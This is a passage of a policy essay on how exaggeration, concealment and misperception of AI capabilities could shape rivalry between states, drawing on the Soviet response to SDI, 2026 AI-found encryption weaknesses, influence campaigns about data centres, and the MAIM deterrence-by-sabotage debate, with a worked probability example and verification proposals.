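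A Soviet commission under the scientist Evgeny Velikhov concluded early on that prototypes of laser and similar weapons were unlikely before about 2000. In July 1985 the leadership nevertheless approved two large programmes, one for missile defences on the ground and one for weapons in space. This approval is weaker evidence of reflexive control than it appears, because most of the projects were older than the decision, and the decision did not commit anyone to deploying anything. The aim was to build a technical base by 1995. The defence industry had also added almost every launcher and satellite it was working on to the programmes, including the Mir space station, probably to make its funding more secure.

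The most dramatic project was Skif, a laser for attacking satellites, begun in 1976. The industry rushed to launch a test craft in May 1987, but a software error kept it from reaching orbit, and work had stopped by September. By then Moscow preferred countermeasures that were fairly cheap and mostly used proven technology, such as rotating a missile so that a laser could not keep heating one spot, or shortening the time its engines burn. Moscow kept most of these as contingency plans.

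SDI diverted some Soviet money, but about two years of accelerated research is unlikely to have exhausted the Soviet economy. Viktor Murakhovsky, a Russian military editor quoted in Space Daily's *How USSR Rose Victorious in Reagan's Star Wars Race*, denies any connection between SDI and Soviet space weapons. He goes too far, because the Soviet weapons industry plainly used SDI to win resources. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, has long felt that it played some part in ending the Cold War, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. Podvig thinks it made arms control harder. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Moscow offered far-reaching cuts in offensive weapons, then withdrew the offer when Washington refused to limit SDI.

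Even a ruinous Soviet reaction to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) would count as reflexive control only if Washington had wanted that reaction and passed Moscow information to bring it about. SDI was a real research programme, and a rival can overreact to a real programme without anyone having planned it.

The Soviet records are more useful for showing how exaggeration spreads inside a government. The defence industry was enthusiastic about SDI because a frightening American programme justified Soviet ones, and its plans took almost no account of political and military leaders' worries about the effects of missile defences. Detailed knowledge of what SDI could and could not do eventually calmed Moscow. Some of that knowledge was public, since Velikhov and his colleagues had worked with American scientists on open reports.

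### Boasting and hiding

A state could gain something by exaggerating its AI or by concealing it, but either could backfire.

| What the state does | What it hopes for | How it can backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerates to deter | The rival thinks that attacking or competing is hopeless | The rival attacks while it still can, or races harder |
| Exaggerates to cause waste | The rival pours money into a dead end | The rival's research succeeds |
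| Hides progress to avoid trade restrictions | Foreign governments see no reason to block sales of advanced chips | Once they find out, they assume that other quiet projects are hiding something too |
| Hides progress to avoid sabotage or attack | The rival sees no urgent target | The rival takes risks it would have avoided had it known |

Tricking a rival into wasteful spending is probably a worse plan in AI than it was in missile defence. A space laser that doesn't work is worth little, but a country that overbuilds data centres to match an imaginary breakthrough can still use them, and might even achieve the breakthrough its rival had faked.

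Companies have their own reasons to exaggerate, such as attracting investors, and to keep secrets, such as protecting a product. A foreign intelligence service that hears a bold claim therefore has to ask whether it is meant for a rival government, for shareholders or for nobody in particular.

### Why AI is harder to check than missiles

Missile silos don't move, and satellites can photograph them. Flight tests are visible from a distance. If two governments agree to cut their arsenals, each can watch the other destroy its missiles.

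An AI model is a file that its owner can copy or keep unreleased. The data centre where it was trained looks the same whether the result was a customer service assistant or a system for finding flaws in enemy networks. Outsiders can learn something by estimating how many chips and how much electricity a data centre uses, but they can't tell how well researchers used them. In January 2025, Chinese state-linked accounts celebrated the low cost of a new model from DeepSeek, according to Graphika, a firm that analyses online networks. If a cheap model can compete with expensive ones, counting chips is a less reliable way to judge who is ahead.

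It is also much easier to prove that you have a capability than that you lack one. A laboratory can demonstrate a skill by solving a problem set by a sceptic. But if its model fails the problem, the sceptic can suspect that the laboratory told it to fail or has a better model elsewhere. Exaggeration is therefore easier to expose than concealment, provided that whoever makes the claim agrees to a test.

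### The encryption warnings of 2026

A laboratory sometimes has good reasons to refuse a test. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public.

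Withholding the details was responsible, because publishing them would have helped criminals and spies before anyone could fix the weaknesses. According to The Record, Britain's cybersecurity agency has confirmed that the discovery is new and valid. But the agency learned of it from Washington, and officials in Beijing or Moscow have no comparable way to check. They must guess how serious the weaknesses are and whether the Americans can now read their messages.

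*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of seemingly mixed messages that left even American cybersecurity specialists struggling to judge AI's threat to encryption. The National Security Agency urged faster upgrades on the same day that it and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin plunged, and a US official said that people did not have to hoard food. Chinese audiences were following as well. *NSA and Big Tech sound alarm over AI threat to encryption* (2026), from China's state broadcaster CGTN, quotes an American executive as warning, "Do not underestimate it."

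Published findings are much easier to judge. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a faster attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that anyone can check an attack like the one on HAWK by running the code for a few hours against a weakened version and seeing whether it recovers the secret key. The AES result is harder to check because it makes an attack faster without making it practical. A computer-checked proof helps, but a human expert still has to confirm that the theorem means what people think it means.

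A rival that believes the December warning and upgrades its encryption early has probably spent its money well, but it risks believing rumours too. That same week, people speculated that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a 55-year-old mathematical problem with large implications for encryption. A government without a reliable account of the secret findings has little to check such a rumour against.

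### Campaigns about AI

Some governments already try to influence what foreigners think about AI. China's campaign around the launch of DeepSeek's model was mostly open. Chinese diplomats, embassies and state media amplified coverage of the launch and promoted the idea that it challenged American dominance, according to Graphika findings reported in the Taipei Times. American technology shares fell sharply within days, but the campaign probably contributed little to the fall, since the model was real and investors could try it themselves.

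Covert campaigns have also tried to turn Americans against the data centres that AI depends on. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes accounts, probably from China, whose operators prompted ChatGPT in Chinese for posts in the voices of Americans from many backgrounds. OpenAI banned these accounts and a second group that wrote about tariffs. According to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026), neither group seemed to have been effective.

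In August 2026 X, the social media company, said it had investigated suspected Chinese influence operations and identified 200,000 accounts, about 200 of which were posting about AI and energy in a way that could manipulate the debate. Walker (2026), in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, cites this figure alongside a survey in which 61 per cent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 points in a few months. OpenAI and the AI businesses of X's owner, Elon Musk, need data centres, so both companies benefit if the opposition looks foreign. This doesn't make their findings false, but neither company has shown that a government ordered the posts or that the posts changed anyone's vote.

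Exaggerated suspicion of foreign influence may be doing more harm than the accounts. Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a planned Utah data centre, claimed "irrefutable" evidence that protesters were working for the Chinese government, and later said he had none. Richards (2026) argues in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* that linking dissent to foreigners makes the dissent easier to dismiss. An American leader who accepted O'Leary's claim would misread both China and American voters.

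Very little published writing seems to treat the AI race as a trap, the way some Russians treat SDI. Chinese officials more often complain that foreigners exaggerate the Chinese threat to hold China back. In November 2026 Britain's cybersecurity agency reportedly judged it "highly likely" that China would frequently use AI for hacking by 2028. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman replied that London was using old accusations about cyberattacks to suppress China's AI development, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026). In the United States, Republicans in Congress mostly suspect rivals of trying to slow the country down, not of luring it into overspending. The Soviet experience suggests that the trap theory is rare partly because the people best placed to argue for it often work for organisations that a race would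 fund.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Beliefs about who is ahead would matter much more if governments were ready to act on them by force, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that they will be. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They describe a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

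AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* summarises an argument for deterring states from building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The argument is that a state that builds such a system will either keep control of it, and could then threaten its rivals, or lose control of it, which could endanger everyone. Rivals lose in both cases, so they have reason to threaten cyberattacks on the project beforehand. If the threat is credible, no state tries to build superintelligence and the cyberattacks are unnecessary. The argument is modelled on mutual assured destruction, under which neither nuclear power strikes first because the other would retaliate.

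Critics object that the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails because AI progress is harder to detect than a nuclear attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that states cannot reliably observe a rival's progress, so they might sabotage a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that capable states would threaten projects they saw as imminent dangers whether or not anyone recommended it, so the useful question is which measures would make those threats stable.

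This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that states would refrain. It answers the critics less well, because a state would act on its beliefs about a project, which may be wrong. Deterrence by sabotage also makes the observation problem worse, because the threat gives a laboratory more reason to hide its work the closer it gets to success.

### A false alarm about a lead

Suppose Belmar's leaders think there is a 5 per cent chance that a laboratory in Arvenia is about to build a decisive AI system. They estimate that they would lose ten times as much from such a system as from sabotaging the laboratory, including any retaliation, and that sabotage would work half the time. By these estimates, sabotage is worthwhile if the chance that the laboratory is about to build the system is above 20 per cent (0.5 × 10 × 0.2 = 1).

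Now the laboratory announces a major discovery and withholds the details for good reasons. Belmar's analysts think that a laboratory close to a decisive system would do this 60 per cent of the time, and an ordinary leading laboratory 10 per cent of the time. Their estimate of the chance that the laboratory is close to a decisive system rises from 5 to 24 per cent (0.03 ÷ 0.125). Belmar attacks, even though by its own estimate there is a 76 per cent chance that the laboratory is not close to one.

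Nobody in Arvenia lied, but somebody could produce the same result on purpose. A third state that wanted both countries weakened could forge an internal memo from the laboratory. An agency in Belmar could exaggerate the evidence to get a bigger budget, as the Soviet defence industry did with SDI.

A manipulator could also change how much Belmar's leaders think is at stake, without changing their 5 per cent estimate. If they believed that losing the race would harm Belmar a hundred times as much as carrying out sabotage, the threshold would fall to 2 per cent, and they would attack even if no announcement were made. Sweeping public claims about what superintelligence will do for the first country to get it may therefore be as dangerous as false claims about who is close to it.

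Sabotage could then lead to war in the usual ways, for instance if the attack on the data centre also cut the power to a radar station. The reverse error is also possible, because large computing projects fail for ordinary reasons and an Arvenian government that expected sabotage might blame Belmar for a software fault.

### What rivals could check

Some claims can be tested without revealing the method behind them. Belmar could generate a key pair for a signature scheme, keep the private key, and ask the laboratory to forge a signature. Success would prove that the laboratory can break the scheme, and its technique would stay private. But the test would also reveal to everyone which scheme is weak, which Anthropic and OpenAI chose not to do in December. A compromise would be to show the result only to a few experts whom both governments trust, if such people exist.

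Audits would help detect concealment. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord might give Washington a better view of American laboratories, but it would reassure Beijing only if Beijing saw the results. That looks unlikely, since The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he refused such cooperation around the time of the accord, despite progress at his summit with Xi Jinping. Audits of declared data centres also couldn't rule out undeclared ones.

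But Belmar doesn't need certainty in the example. Suppose inspectors would notice a decisive project 90 per cent of the time, and would wrongly report one 10 per cent of the time when there was none. If they found nothing, Belmar's estimate would fall from 24 per cent to about 3 per cent (0.024 ÷ 0.708), far below the level at which it would attack. Even a mediocre inspection could prevent that attack, though it would not stop leaders whose threshold had already fallen to 2 per cent.

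Governments can do some of this alone. They can have scientists whose budgets don't depend on the answer assess a rival's claims and report directly to the leadership. Washington and Beijing could also ask each other about an alarming announcement before acting on it, through the channel for AI incidents they agreed to set up in September 2026. The reply might be a lie, but a government that is only 24 per cent sure of a threat can usually take a day to ask.
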